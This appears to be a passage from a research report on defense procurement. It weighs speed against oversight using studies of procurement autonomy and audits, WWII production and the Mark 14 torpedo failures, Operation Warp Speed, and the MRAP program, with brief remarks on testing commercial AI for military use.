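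Neither place required projects to wait for the monitor's approval. That may be why the monitoring did not slow the work, although the studies did not test this explanation directly.

### Prices and corruption when officials have a free hand

In *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when approval becomes less of an obstacle. They worked with the provincial government of Punjab, Pakistan, on an experiment with 600 procurement officers in 26 districts. They shifted authority from monitors to some of the officers and offered some officers bonuses for good performance.

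Bandiera and colleagues report that giving purchasing officers more autonomy, with no bonus, reduced prices by 9 percent without reducing quality. The effect was stronger where the monitor tended to delay approvals until the end of the fiscal year. Bonuses had little effect except where monitors approved purchases promptly, so an officer's own motivation seems to matter only if nobody else is holding up the purchase. The researchers concluded in VoxDev's *Autonomy* that checks before a purchase probably do more harm than good in many places, and recommended more freedom combined with rigorous audits afterwards.

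The obvious danger is corruption. Decarolis, Fisman and colleagues (2020), in *Rules, Discretion, and Corruption in Procurement*, looked for it in more than 200,000 Italian auctions for public works between 2000 and 2016. They matched the owners and top employees of bidding firms to a confidential list of people whom Italy's domestic security agency suspected of crimes, including corruption. Firms with a corruption suspect in one of these positions won 17 percent of public works. These firms were no more likely to win when officials invited the bidders than when anyone could bid. But when officials invited fewer bidders than the law required, the chance that such a firm would win rose by 1.9 percentage points, or about 11 percent.

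Italy raised the value limit for invitation-only auctions from €300,000 to €1 million. These auctions grew from 10 percent of all auctions in 2006 to 60 percent in 2012. Decarolis and colleagues estimate that the extra discretion this gave buyers reduced delays by 14 percent and increased wins by suspect firms by only 0.05 percent.

The actual damage could be greater, because the list leaves out anyone who never aroused suspicion. Italian authorities also used the riskier kinds of auction less often in places where an official was under investigation. Discretion may have done so little damage partly because dishonest offices had less of it, and a country that gave every office the same freedom might do worse. In the published version of the study, Decarolis and colleagues emphasize competition as the safeguard. That safeguard works for road repairs, but not for a weapon like the Sentinel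 missile, which has only one possible supplier.

### Why officers leave discretion unused

Audits after the purchase can also have bad effects. *Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2023) compares public bodies just above and just below the cutoffs that Chile's comptroller uses when selecting bodies for audit. The government had been trying to get officials to hold more auctions, but after an audit they held fewer and signed more contracts directly with suppliers of their choice. They justified more than half of this shift by claiming an emergency. Competition fell, and value for money apparently fell too, since prices rose for the products that the researchers could compare.

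The cause seems to have been the auditors' checklist. It had 53 possible checks aimed mainly at auctions but only four to seven for direct contracts. A buyer who chose an auction, the more open procedure, therefore had many more chances to make a mistake that an auditor would find. Formal penalties were rare, but 73 percent of officers surveyed thought the overall consequences of a detected infraction were at least as bad as losing 5 percent of a year's income.

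American officers also worry about auditors, but they respond by choosing the more formal procedure. For commercial products, they can use simplified buying far above the normal threshold. In a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *A Comparative Analysis of FAR Part 13 vs. FAR Part 15*, Cusic and Ray (2025) examined 1,964 Army purchases between $250,000 and $7.5 million that seemed to qualify. Officers used the simplified procedure for 14.4 percent and full negotiation under Part 15 of the federal rules for 42.6 percent. Another quarter were orders under existing contracts, which can also be quick, so the 14.4 percent figure somewhat exaggerates officers' reluctance to use faster procedures.

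Cusic and Ray interviewed nine experienced contracting officers to find out why. Several said that "using 15 feels safer", because the documents Part 15 requires give them something to show an auditor, a lawyer or a losing bidder. Lawyers and policy advisers, who have no authority to sign contracts, often steered them towards Part 15. Some officers wrongly believed that the simplified procedure required them to accept the lowest price. Others worked in offices where nobody used the simplified procedure. One said of the section of the rules that allows it, "When leadership doesn't talk about 13.5, no one uses it".

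Nine interviews are too few to show how common these attitudes are, but they help explain why the officers interviewed avoided simplified buying when those Carril studied kept purchases below a threshold to get it. Everyone uses simplified buying below the normal threshold. For a $3 million purchase it looks like an exception, and the officer who chose it may have to defend that choice alone, whereas officers rarely get into trouble for being too careful. Cusic and Ray propose reversing the burden by requiring officers to write a short explanation whenever they choose full negotiation for a purchase that qualifies for the simpler route. The Pentagon's current reforms give officials more discretion, but this evidence suggests that many will not use it unless their superiors and auditors also change what they criticize.

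### From small contracts to weapons

Contracts between $50,000 and $300,000 account for only 4 percent of the spending in Carril's data. He excluded research and development, and nearly all the contracts he studied had fixed prices. Weapons developers often work under cost-reimbursement contracts, which are closer to the time-and-materials contracts where Calvo and colleagues found oversight least harmful. In Carril's model, scrutiny also becomes more worthwhile as contracts grow, provided its cost grows more slowly than the contract's value.

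Faults in weapons can also take longer to appear than faults in ordinary purchases. An office soon notices if its furniture arrives late or broken, but a missile that cannot cope with enemy jamming may be delivered on time, pass its maker's trials and sit in storage for years before anyone fires it in combat. If an independent test exposes the fault earlier, fixing it will take a contract change, more time and more money. The contract would then look worse on Carril's measures because the weapon had been tested properly. None of these studies examined independent testing, so they do not support cutting it.

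Still, these findings seem to conflict with the record of major programs, where CSIS researchers found that looser oversight brought no gain in speed and IDA's data suggest that Packard's reforms made extreme cost growth rarer. Some of the difference arises because a small purchase may wait until the paperwork is finished, while engineers on a large program can keep working during a review. The checks also serve different purposes. Packard's reforms were meant to stop the Pentagon from committing to unproven technology, and avoiding one disaster can save enough money to cover the cost of many reviews. There is much less to discover before a routine purchase of a known product.

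The program records may also be misleading. The studies of small contracts are stronger evidence about the contracts they cover, and they give good reason to simplify routine buying as long as several firms can compete.

The military could buy much commercial AI that way. But one office might use a model to help draft letters while another uses the same model, bought at the same price, to help choose targets, and a dollar threshold would treat the two purchases alike. The evidence for buying quickly applies to both transactions, but the targeting system would need far more testing before anyone relied on it.

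## Production surges in the Second World War and Operation Warp Speed

People who want faster procurement often point to what the United States has done in emergencies. Between 1940 and 1945 it built about 300,000 military aircraft and thousands of ships. In 2020 it helped get COVID-19 vaccines into use within a year. Both efforts saved time largely by spending money early on work that might be wasted. Officials also sometimes skipped tests, and those decisions have a much worse record.

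### Paying for speed

After Germany conquered France in 1940, Congress appropriated more than $10.5 billion for defence, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Special Committee to Investigate the National Defense Program*. Many companies did not want to build arms factories that could stand empty after the war, so the government financed roughly two-thirds of the new manufacturing plant. The government's Defense Plant Corporation owned many of the factories and leased them to the firms that ran them.

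In peacetime the services usually had to publish a specification, collect sealed bids and accept the lowest. This process was slow and worked badly when nobody knew what a new bomber would cost. From the summer of 1940, Congress let the services choose a firm and negotiate with it. Under many of the new contracts, the government repaid the firm's costs and added a fixed fee, so work could start before they agreed on a price, but the firm had little reason to economize.

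By 1942 weapons production was limited more by metal than by money. Officials gave urgent orders priority ratings that moved them ahead of others, but issued more top ratings than the mills could fill. From 1943 the Controlled Materials Plan gave each agency a fixed quantity of steel, copper and aluminium to divide among its programs, so an agency that wanted more of one weapon had to build less of another. The government had also freed factories and workers by stopping civilian car production in February 1942, which a procurement office could not do in peacetime.

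Once plants, contracts and metal were in place, factories could fill very large orders for a single design. Changing the design disrupted the production line, so aircraft makers often kept building the same version and sent the finished planes to modification centres, where mechanics added newer equipment.

### Liberty ships

The Liberty ship was a plain cargo ship with an old-fashioned steam engine and a speed of about 11 knots. The American Bureau of Shipping's *Workhorse of the Fleet* traces the ship's origins to a British shipbuilding mission. Eighteen American yards built about 2,700 of them. The first took 244 days to build, and the average later fell to 42. Workers built large sections away from the slipway and then joined them by welding, which was faster than riveting and easier to teach. In November 1942 one of the industrialist Henry Kaiser's yards launched the Robert E. Peary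 less than five days after laying the keel. The feat was done for publicity and depended on extensive advance assembly, but the ship served through the war and lasted until 1963.

Other hulls cracked. American merchant ships suffered nearly 1,500 serious fractures during the war, and three Liberty ships broke in half. In January 1943 the Schenectady, a tanker that another Kaiser yard had finished two and a half months ahead of schedule, split in two at its mooring. Constance Tipper, a metallurgist at Cambridge, later showed that the steel became brittle in the cold, though many people had blamed hurried and inexperienced welders. Cracks often started at the square corners of hatches. In a welded hull they could run from one plate to the next, while a riveted joint tended to stop them. Engineers reinforced the corners and added riveted straps, and serious fractures became rarer even though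 the yards were still building quickly.

Wartime shipyards built hundreds of hulls by a new method, welding, before anyone understood how the steel would behave in them. Stricter inspection would have caught some bad welds, but the steel standards at the time did not require a test of toughness at low temperatures, so an inspector who followed them could still have passed a dangerous plate.

### How much the builders learned

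In 1936 the aeronautical engineer T. P. Wright described how the cost of an aircraft falls as a factory builds more of them. Economists call this a learning curve. In its simplest form, if the first unit takes *a* hours of labour, unit number *n* takes *a* × *n*^(−*b*) hours, where *b* measures how quickly the hours fall. Each time the unit number doubles, the hours fall by the same proportion. If that proportion is 20 percent, the second unit takes 80 percent as long as the first, the fourth takes 64 percent and the sixty-fourth takes 26 percent.

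The curve fits wartime data well, but this does not prove that experience caused the savings. Costs might have fallen anyway, through better machines or new methods from elsewhere. The war helps to separate these causes because the government ordered weapons for military reasons, not because they had become cheap. Across a range of American military products, experience and a general trend over time each account for about half of the fall in cost. If an item's cost fell to a quarter of its starting level, experience alone would have cut it only to about half. A buyer who places a bigger order will therefore probably get only part of the saving.

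Earlier researchers had treated the shipyards' equipment as roughly constant, but the economist Peter Thompson, using wartime archives, found in 2001 that the government had kept investing in it. This investment explained much of what they had called learning. Thompson also found, from records of fractures, that some of the measured productivity gains came from lower quality. Hurried welding takes fewer hours, and the productivity statistics don't reflect the poorer work. Even so, most Liberty ships did their job, and poorer work is unlikely to explain most of a nearly sixfold cut in building time.

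Researchers had also thought that yards quickly lost know-how as workers left. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) found that this loss was much smaller than earlier estimates and may have been zero. The finding is encouraging for keeping production going with a changing workforce, but it is weaker evidence about restarting a line after years of closure, because the wartime yards were busy almost throughout.

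### A bomber in production before it worked

The B-29 bomber was a much more ambitious design than the Liberty ship, with a pressurised cabin, remotely controlled guns and a new engine, the Wright R-3350. On September 6, 1941, the Army Air Forces ordered 250 of them, more than a year before the first prototype flew. In February 1943 an engine fire brought down the second prototype in Seattle, killing all eleven men aboard and about twenty people on the ground, but the factories kept building the bomber.

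By the end of 1943, factories had delivered nearly 100 B-29 bombers, but only about 15 were fit to fly. The modification centres could not keep up with the changes each plane needed. In March 1944 the head of the Army Air Forces, General Henry Arnold, sent factory workers and extra staff to bases in Kansas, where they worked outdoors in the cold and finished 150 aircraft in about five weeks. B-29s flew their first combat mission that June, though engine fires continued to kill crews.

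A backup has to be started early to be ready when the first choice fails, and the Army started its backup for the B-29's engine too late. It sent an early B-29 to General Motors in November 1943 to be fitted with a different engine, but that aircraft did not fly until December 1944, six months after the bomber had entered combat.

Building factories during development probably brought the B-29 into the war many months sooner. But the military had to pay to rebuild finished aircraft, and it sent crews up with engines that commanders knew were dangerous. Commanders could defend this in 1944, when a delay would also have led to deaths. The case for this approach is much weaker in peacetime, and Packard's later "fly before you buy" policy called for testing weapons before committing to production.

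### A torpedo that nobody had tested properly

The Navy began designing the Mark 14, its main submarine torpedo, in 1931 and had a decade of peace to test it. The torpedo carried a secret magnetic exploder, meant to detonate beneath a ship, where the hull had no armour. Matthews (2011), in *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study*, counts only two live shots before production, one of which failed. The Bureau of Ordnance, the Navy's weapons office, admits in the *Torpedoes* chapter of its own history that it ran no destructive test of the exploder between a successful shot in May 1926 and the war. Torpedoes cost about $10,000 each, and the Navy wanted to recover them after practice.

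One station at Newport, Rhode Island, designed, built and tested the torpedoes, so no one outside it checked its methods. Secrecy made this worse. Until 1941, most submarine crews did not know that the magnetic exploder existed.

The torpedo had three serious faults:

| Fault | Why peacetime tests missed it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| It ran about 10 feet too deep | The depth recorder had the same error as the depth control, and practice heads were lighter than real warheads | The bureau admitted the error on August 1, 1942 |
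| The magnetic exploder often fired too early | Most tests took place in one magnetic latitude, without live warheads | The Pacific Fleet's commander ordered crews to disable it in mid-1943 |
| The contact firing pin jammed on a square hit | Engineers had strengthened the spring in the 1930s, but torpedoes then became faster | Crews received working exploders from September 1943 |

Each fault hid another. When a torpedo passed far below a ship, its magnetic exploder could not detect the ship. Once crews corrected the depth, the magnetic exploders began to go off too early. Crews saw how often torpedoes failed to explode on direct hits only after they had disabled the magnetic exploders.

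The bureau had received warnings. In 1938 a destroyer command in California found mud on the noses of practice torpedoes fired in 90 feet of water, but the bureau's investigator blamed poor maintenance and rough handling. The following year a physicist reported that Newport was not testing the exploder properly, and the remedies that followed were inadequate. In the first weeks of the war, submarines defending the Philippines fired at least 96 torpedoes and sank three ships. Experts sent by the bureau to Pearl Harbor blamed the crews.

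The bureau had some reason for doubt. Submariners thought about 10 percent of their torpedoes exploded early, while the bureau's own analysis of combat reports suggested no more than 2 percent. As late as mid-1943, a submarine command reported only nine contact failures among more than 1,800 torpedoes. Some captains hit with over 60 percent of their shots and others with less than 10 percent, which made human error look plausible. But the reports came from men looking through periscopes, often at night, and the bureau relied on them for too long when it could have run a simple test.

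Inexpensive tests showed why American submarine torpedoes were failing. In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood had torpedoes fired through a fishing net off Australia and measured the holes to see how deep they ran. By then submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes in combat, worth about $8 million. In July 1943 the submarine Tinosa repeatedly hit a large Japanese tanker with torpedoes that did not explode. Lockwood's staff then fired torpedoes into a Hawaiian cliff and dropped dummy warheads from a crane onto steel plates. They found that the firing pin was weak and made a lighter one.

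Matthews points out that finding and fixing all three faults took 21 months of war. The torpedo had been developed slowly but not tested well, and the wartime shortage then made commanders reluctant to use torpedoes for tests. The bureau's chief eventually ordered that no torpedo device become standard until it had passed tests in conditions as close to battle as possible, and today's operational test office exists for much the same reason.

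Even a sound design could be hard to produce in quantity. When a new factory at Forest Park, Illinois, started making the Mark 15, the destroyers' torpedo, its managers found that much of the method existed only in Newport workers' memories and notebooks. Because cadmium was scarce, the factory then plated some parts with zinc, which corroded and clogged the engines, and the Navy had to recall the torpedoes. The Navy eventually bought about 11,000 Mark 15s and had almost 9,000 left at the end of the war.

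### The Truman Committee and excess profits

Negotiated contracts and hurried building created opportunities for waste. Harry Truman, then a little-known senator from Missouri, toured military bases for 10,000 miles and found that contractors received a fixed profit however inefficient they were, according to *The Truman Committee*. On March 1, 1941, the Senate created a seven-member committee, chaired by Truman, with a $15,000 budget.

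Before his first hearing, Truman read the reports of a congressional committee that had investigated the conduct of the Civil War, and he decided not to follow that committee's example. His committee stayed out of military strategy, as the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center's *Fighting Waste* notes. He asked the public for evidence, and thousands of people wrote in. Members visited sites, took testimony and published reports, but contractors did not need their permission to proceed. Like the anti-corruption group in Peru, the committee could watch a project without holding it up.

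At the Indiantown Gap army camp in Pennsylvania, construction cost more than ten times the original estimate of $125,000. The contract for Fort Leonard Wood, a camp in Missouri, included 17 miles of railway to carry building supplies, but the builders could not finish the line in time, so trucks brought everything in. In response, the army changed how it awarded contracts.

The committee also found inspection failures. An Army inspector who complained about rough bearings at Wright Aeronautical was told that "during war time we couldn't be too choosey." Employees said managers deliberately misplaced the paperwork on bad parts so they could ship them. The Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* links defective engines from the parent company, Curtiss-Wright, to the deaths of student pilots, and reports that Carnegie-Illinois Steel falsified quality records for steel used in ships. In December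 1942 prosecutors charged Anaconda Wire and Cable with supplying defective wire for combat use, a case that the Defense Media Network's *Senator Harry S Truman and the Truman Committee* connects to the committee's work.

Wright also made the B-29's engine. Better inspection might have kept badly made engines out of aircraft, but it could not have fixed a design that was still immature. Engineers and test pilots needed time to do that.

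When the United States entered the war, critics in the White House and Congress wanted to dissolve the committee because they thought it would get in the way. It continued, and over three years it heard 1,798 witnesses and issued 51 reports. Time magazine repeats an estimate that it saved up to $15 billion. Nobody can verify that figure, because nobody knows what contractors would have charged without the committee. Its record on particular frauds is better evidence of its value. The U.S. Senate Historical Office reports that critics accused the committee of avoiding complaints about racial discrimination by contractors and of going easy on a senator whose contractor friend had given him a swimming pool.

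To limit high prices, Congress passed a law in April 1942 that let officials reopen a contract after work had begun or finished and take back profits they considered excessive. This procedure, called renegotiation, let the services order goods before anyone knew what they should cost and correct the price later. Contractors gave up roughly $10 billion before tax, but the net gain was far smaller because the wartime tax on excess profits would have taken most of that money anyway. Renegotiation could also penalise a firm for becoming efficient, although officials were supposed to allow for good performance. Because it only recovered money, it could not help crews who had been issued defective torpedoes.

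### What Operation Warp Speed did in parallel

On May 15, 2020, the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between the Pentagon and the health department to develop, make and distribute COVID-19 vaccines. The Pentagon brought staff experienced in large contracts and logistics, and signed some of the main agreements under other transaction authority. The goal was 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. Developing a vaccine normally takes about ten years or longer, according to GAO. Americans received the first authorized doses on December 14, 2020.

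GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes how companies sped up vaccine development. They combined phases of human trials or ran them at the same time. Some did certain animal studies alongside human trials, or used data from earlier vaccines based on the same technology. Most importantly, they began large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether the vaccines worked. A company would normally wait, because it would have to throw the doses away if the trial failed.

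The government took on much of that risk. It supported six vaccine candidates that used several technologies, and had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020. Pfizer paid for its own development, but the government agreed in July 2020 to buy 100 million doses for $1.95 billion if regulators authorized the vaccine. Moderna received public money for development as well. Warp Speed was therefore only partly responsible for the Pfizer vaccine, though a guaranteed buyer made it safer for the company to expand production.

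The companies still had to show that the vaccines worked. Each collected safety and antibody data from a small group before it began a large trial. For the two vaccines authorized in December 2020, the trials showed about 95 percent efficacy, and researchers had monitored participants for about two months after the second dose. High infection rates helped, since a trial can end sooner when more people in the placebo group fall ill.

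Two months is a short time, and even a large trial can miss a rare side effect. If 20,000 people receive a vaccine and none has a particular reaction, statisticians can rule out a rate above about 1 in 7,000 with 95 percent confidence, but not a rate of 1 in a million. In April 2021, monitoring after release found six cases of an unusual blood clot among nearly seven million recipients of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, which Warp Speed had also supported, and regulators paused its use. The trial had been too small to reveal the danger. GAO's *COVID-19* (2020) had already called for more openness about emergency authorizations, which mattered because the public had to trust decisions made unusually fast.

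Some bottlenecks remained despite the funding. By January 31, 2021, companies had released 63.7 million doses, well short of the 300 million goal. Some manufacturers waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that had once arrived within a week. The government put priority ratings on 18 supply contracts, much as it had in the 1940s, and the Pentagon lent 16 people to two plants as quality control staff. The government also funded the AstraZeneca and Sanofi vaccines, which never received US authorization. In 2021 a Baltimore factory contaminated up to 15 million doses of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, but quality checks stopped those doses from reaching patients.

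That loss is an example of financial risk, the chance that the buyer pays for something it cannot use. Safety risk is the chance that people get hurt because they rely on something that is dangerous or does not work. Warp Speed accepted a great deal of financial risk but much less safety risk, because it kept the large trials. The B-29 program accepted both. The Navy took a serious safety risk with the Mark 14 to save the cost of some torpedoes, and it did not get the weapon any sooner.

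### Known designs and new inventions

A surge in production is easiest when the buyer already knows what to build. The Liberty ship was slow and dated, but shipyards could build thousands from the same design. In 1942 the shipbuilder Henry Kaiser also took on a new design when he and the aircraft maker Howard Hughes won an $18 million contract to build three giant wooden flying boats within two years. Kaiser dropped out, and Hughes completed only one, which flew once, in November 1947. The government could offer both projects money and priority, but these could not guarantee that engineering problems would be solved by a given date.

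The COVID-19 vaccines were new, but scientists had worked on the underlying technologies for years, and earlier research on related coronaviruses had shown them what part of the virus to target. Warp Speed shortened the last stages of this longer effort, so it did not show that a government can get any invention it wants within a year.

Famous successes are also a biased sample. The United States put the B-29 heavy bomber into production despite engines that often caught fire, and Germany did the same with the Heinkel He 177. The B-29 succeeded, but Germany built more than 1,000 He 177s and got little use from them. Studying either bomber alone could mislead a researcher about whether early production works. Estimating how often it works would require a list of all the programs that tried it, including cancelled and forgotten ones. The cases in this section also combined special powers, huge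 budgets and public urgency, so they cannot show how much time any single change would save in an ordinary year.

Repeated production matters less for military AI than it did for ships, because copying a finished model costs little. Drones, chips and data centres are more like wartime ships, and Ukraine's drone surge is a current example. For AI software, Warp Speed is a more useful precedent because it paid for later steps while tests continued. An armed force could install computers, train users and prepare secure networks before it knew whether a model was good enough, and would lose only money if the model failed.

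A vaccine stays the same after its trial, but a supplier may update an AI model every few weeks. The Bureau of Ordnance made a similar mistake with its torpedoes when it kept adding explosive, which changed how they ran. The practice heads no longer matched the real ones, so old test results were falsely reassuring. A military that accepts frequent model updates needs tests it can repeat just as often.

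## Audits of urgent buying for Iraq and Afghanistan

The United States fought in Iraq and Afghanistan without converting its economy to war production, so commanders with urgent needs had to rely on a peacetime acquisition system. Their main problem was the improvised explosive device (IED), a homemade bomb planted beside or under a road. By mid-2008, IEDs accounted for about 75 percent of casualties. The Pentagon created special procedures for meeting urgent needs and spent at least $76.9 billion on those needs between fiscal 2005 and 2010.

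### Where the time went

A request from the field went first to the commander of US forces in that country and then to US Central Command, the headquarters for the region. If both endorsed it, the Joint Staff decided whether the capability gap threatened lives or a mission, a step called validation. A small Pentagon office then assigned the request to a sponsor, usually one of the services. The sponsor picked an organisation to do the work and in most cases found the money. A contracting officer could sign a contract only after all these steps.

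GAO's *Urgent Warfighter Needs* (2012) examined 30 projects from validation to first use. Twenty-six met or expected to meet the two-year limit, and those already in the field had taken a median of 13 months. But 19 of the 30 were behind schedule, 12 of them by three months or more.

Buying a finished product should have been the fastest option, but it was slightly the slowest:

| Type of solution | Projects fielded | Median months from validation to contract | Median months from contract to first use |
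|---|---|---|---|
| Existing product | 8 | 9.5 | 4 |
| Modified product | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| New technology | 4 | 2 | 9 |

The projects that modified a product or developed a new technology all built on work that was under way before anyone assigned the request. The table therefore doesn't show that inventing something takes 11 months, especially as three of the four new technologies answered the same request for surveillance equipment. Most purchases of existing products started from nothing, and officials had to choose the product, find money and arrange a contract. Those steps can take most of a year even when the product is already on the market, as a commercial AI model probably would be.

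Waiting for funds was the biggest early delay. Projects validated in 2008 typically waited eight or nine months, and one for sniper equipment waited 20. By 2010 the typical wait had fallen to a month. Officials credited the improvement to a group of senior leaders that met every three weeks to clear obstacles. But faster funding did not guarantee faster delivery. The 2010 projects were expected to take 17 months in all, compared with 12 for the 2009 projects.

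Contracting came next, and projects that used an existing contract reached an award in a median of 5.5 months, compared with 11.5 months for the others. Letting a firm start work before agreeing on a price, or skipping competition, was also associated with saving about five months, but it risked paying more. One project for handheld fingerprint and eye scanners went through five contracting officers before it had a contract.

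GAO started counting when a need was validated, so these figures leave out the time a commander spent persuading others that the need was real. In the most famous case, most of the delay came before validation.

### The request that stalled

A mine-resistant, ambush-protected vehicle (MRAP) is a heavy armoured truck with a raised, V-shaped hull that deflects blasts away from the crew. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Marine Corps Implementation of the Urgent Universal Needs Process* (2008), the Pentagon knew before the Iraq war that such hulls could cut mine injuries by as much as 70 percent, and that the flat-bottomed Humvee was vulnerable. By October 2004, the Marines already had a few MRAPs in service for engineers who cleared bombs.

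On February 17, 2005, Brigadier General Dennis Hejlik signed an urgent request for 1,169 more mine-resistant, ambush-protected vehicles (MRAPs). That June the head of the Marine Corps, General Michael Hagee, decided to replace every Marine Humvee in Iraq with a factory-armoured version. These Humvees were already in production, and most bombs at the time struck vehicles from the side. The command that processed urgent requests treated Hagee's decision as the answer to Hejlik's request and stopped work on the MRAPs in August. It never sent the request to the council that could have approved it, and an information technology specialist closed the file in November 2006.

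Hagee told the auditors he had not meant to rule out MRAPs. Hejlik told them he had expected the vehicles within two to five years, although in his request he had described the need as immediate and given it top priority. Buying armoured Humvees first was defensible, since they were available and the few MRAPs in Iraq kept breaking down. But nobody with the authority to reject the larger request did so.

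The office also had a heavy workload. Marines submitted 113 urgent requests between January 2005 and August 2006, according to Inside Defense. *MRAP Sheet* (2008), a Military.com commentary, describes staff having to rank armoured trucks against items as small as scope covers. POGO's *Government Audit Marine Corps Rapid Acquisition System Not Effective* reports that a naval audit in 2007 concluded that the process "was not effective".

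In the summer of 2006 insurgents responded to the better-armoured Humvees by attacking from underneath. Commanders had already begun requesting MRAPs again, this time through the joint process. They asked for 185 in May and 1,000 in July. The Marine Corps signed a first contract in November, 21 months after Hejlik's request. On May 2, 2007, Defense Secretary Robert Gates made the MRAP the Pentagon's top acquisition priority. He wrote in his memoir that a newspaper article had drawn his attention to it.

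Public pressure grew afterwards. *MRAP Procurement Case Study* (Gayl, 2007) lists a series of critical newspaper stories and a letter from two senators between May and July. Franz Gayl, a civilian science adviser to the Marines, later alleged that the delay had caused deaths, and his allegations led to the inspector general's audit.

### Nine makers and proven designs

Once the Pentagon had decided, it moved very quickly. Sullivan, GAO's head of acquisition audits, testified in *Defense Acquisitions* (2009) that the first units were ready in October 2007, about 33 months after the original request. Twenty-one of those months passed before the first contract.

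The program set only minimal requirements and accepted only existing designs. No single firm could build enough vehicles, so in early 2007 the Marine Corps gave contracts to nine firms and ordered at least four test vehicles from each. One firm could not deliver in time, and another's trucks fell short of the requirements. Five firms eventually received nearly all the orders. Two others had delivered 110 vehicles that the forces never used, less than 1 percent of the 14,173 ordered by mid-2008. This waste was small, and ordering from several firms spared the Marine Corps from having to guess the best maker in advance.

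The vehicles arrived without radios or bomb jammers because each service used different ones. A government centre in Charleston, South Carolina, installed this equipment in 27 main configurations. The first ten trucks took an average of 14 days each. By March 2008, installation took less than two days, though vehicles still spent over a week at the site.

Gates also gave the program a DX rating, the top priority rating for suppliers. The Pentagon paid to expand steel and tyre production, and the Army waived a rule against foreign armour plate. Some manufacturers bought steel with their own money before they had orders. Total output rose from 10 vehicles in February 2007 to 6,935 by March 2008 and 16,204 by July 2009. The requirement had grown more than tenfold since 2005, and the government eventually ordered nearly 28,000 vehicles for about $45–50 billion.

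Military Periscope's *Audit Discovers Flaws In Marine MRAP Purchase* (2009) reports that the Pentagon's inspector general found the buying command had not properly checked whether the 2007 prices for MRAP vehicles were fair. The military may therefore have overpaid for some of them.

### Testing while the factories ran

Testers began in March 2007 by checking whether the hull protected the crew, which was the most important question. Later phases added bigger bombs and drives of up to 12,000 miles. Troops did not begin trials in realistic conditions until October 2007, after the Pentagon had ordered thousands of vehicles. It ordered thousands more before those trials ended in June 2008.

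All six models protected their crews against the threats in the requirement. But the operational test office judged the RG-31 and the RG-33L unsuitable for sustained use because they broke down too often, according to the Department of Defense's *Mine Resistant Ambush Protected (MRAP) Vehicles*. The Army's own evaluators rated all six suitable "with limitations". By then most of the trucks were already overseas, so engineers had to fix faults in finished vehicles. GAO's *Rapid Acquisition of Mine Resistant Ambush Protected Vehicles* (2008) warned that a design change could mean refitting thousands of them.

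It was still reasonable for the MRAP's testers to check first whether the vehicle protected its occupants and leave reliability for later, because troops were dying in less protective vehicles. The Navy, by contrast, had sent the Mark 14 torpedo to war without checking that it would explode.

The height and weight that protected crews from bombs also made the trucks unstable. Between November 2007 and June 2008 the military recorded at least 66 MRAP accidents, nearly 40 of them rollovers, according to CBS News' *Normal Driving A Risk For Military Trucks*. Five soldiers died. In one case a 19-ton truck turning at 5 miles an hour slid off a soft road shoulder into a canal, and two men drowned. More testing would probably not have removed this danger, which came from the vehicle's basic shape, but it could have led to earlier driver training and better escape hatches.

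The trucks also suited Iraq's roads better than Afghanistan's mountains. In September 2008 the program bought 822 of a smaller model, the Dash, to improve mobility. DOT&E reported that in tests in late 2009 the Dash was unreliable and could not cross Afghan terrain. A purpose-built all-terrain MRAP did much better. GAO found that it arrived ahead of schedule, for an estimated $12.5 billion, and that its managers had applied lessons from the first program.

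### The bills that came later

The original plan was for a small fleet with a short life. Contracts covered one year of support from the makers, with options for more, and supplied one repair specialist for every ten vehicles. This arrangement was impractical for 15,000 trucks of several designs, each with its own parts and repair manuals. The Pentagon had to train military mechanics to take over while the trucks were in combat.

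Congress paid for most of the program through supplemental appropriations, emergency war funding outside the normal budget. This avoided the two-year budget cycle but meant that no service had to show where it would find the money to run the vehicles. GAO noted that the purchase typically accounts for only about 28 percent of a weapon's lifetime cost. At that ratio, every $1 billion spent on vehicles would lead to more than $2.5 billion in later costs if the services kept them.

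*Majority of US MRAPs To Be Scrapped or Stored* (Defense News, 2014) reports that the Army decided to keep 8,585 MRAPs and get rid of 7,456, and planned to put most of those it kept into storage. It shredded many in Afghanistan because shipping them home cost too much. *DLA saves Army millions with Italy in-country MRAP demilitarization* (Joy, 2026) reports that teams in Italy were still disposing of nearly 90 in July 2026.

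The Pentagon bought the trucks to protect soldiers in a particular war, so scrapping them later does not prove that buying them was a mistake. But it might have been able to buy fewer. The Congressional Research Service (2008) reports that in late 2007 the Marines cut their requirement from 3,700 trucks to 2,300, partly because bomb attacks had fallen sharply and the trucks could not follow an enemy off-road.

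### How many lives the trucks saved

Gates said in 2011 that MRAPs had saved "thousands and thousands of lives". The usual evidence for such claims is how crews fared when attacked. Diplomatic Courier's *Morbid Math Unwrapping the Value of the MRAP* gives casualty rates of 6 percent for troops in MRAPs, 15 percent in M1 tanks and 22 percent in armoured Humvees.

Two economists, Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan, doubted that this was the right measure. In *The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas U.S. Army Operations* (2011), they used restricted records to compare monthly deaths in Army battalions as they exchanged light vehicles for medium ones and then medium for heavy. They adjusted for differences between units and for how dangerous each province was in each month. Security rules made them disguise the vehicles' names, but their magazine article on the findings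 identified the heavy type as the MRAP.

Replacing light vehicles with medium ones saved lives in infantry units at a cost of $1.1 million to $24.6 million per life saved, with the study's preferred estimates near the bottom of that range. Replacing medium vehicles with heavy ones made no appreciable difference to deaths. A heavy truck cost about $780,000 over a three-year deployment, and a medium one $345,000. At the study's value of $7.5 million per life, heavy trucks needed to save one extra life for every 17 replacements to justify their extra cost.

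The MRAP program office objected sharply. Gayl replied in an academic journal that researchers should examine casualties attack by attack. He also argued that the study's vehicle counts missed hundreds of early MRAPs, and that the study had not accounted for new tactics and extra troops. In *A comment on evaluating the cost-effectiveness of armored tactical wheeled vehicles*, Rohlfs and Sullivan (2013) conceded that the counts missed some vehicles but thought these were too few to matter. They also pointed out that their monthly adjustments covered changes that affected every unit.

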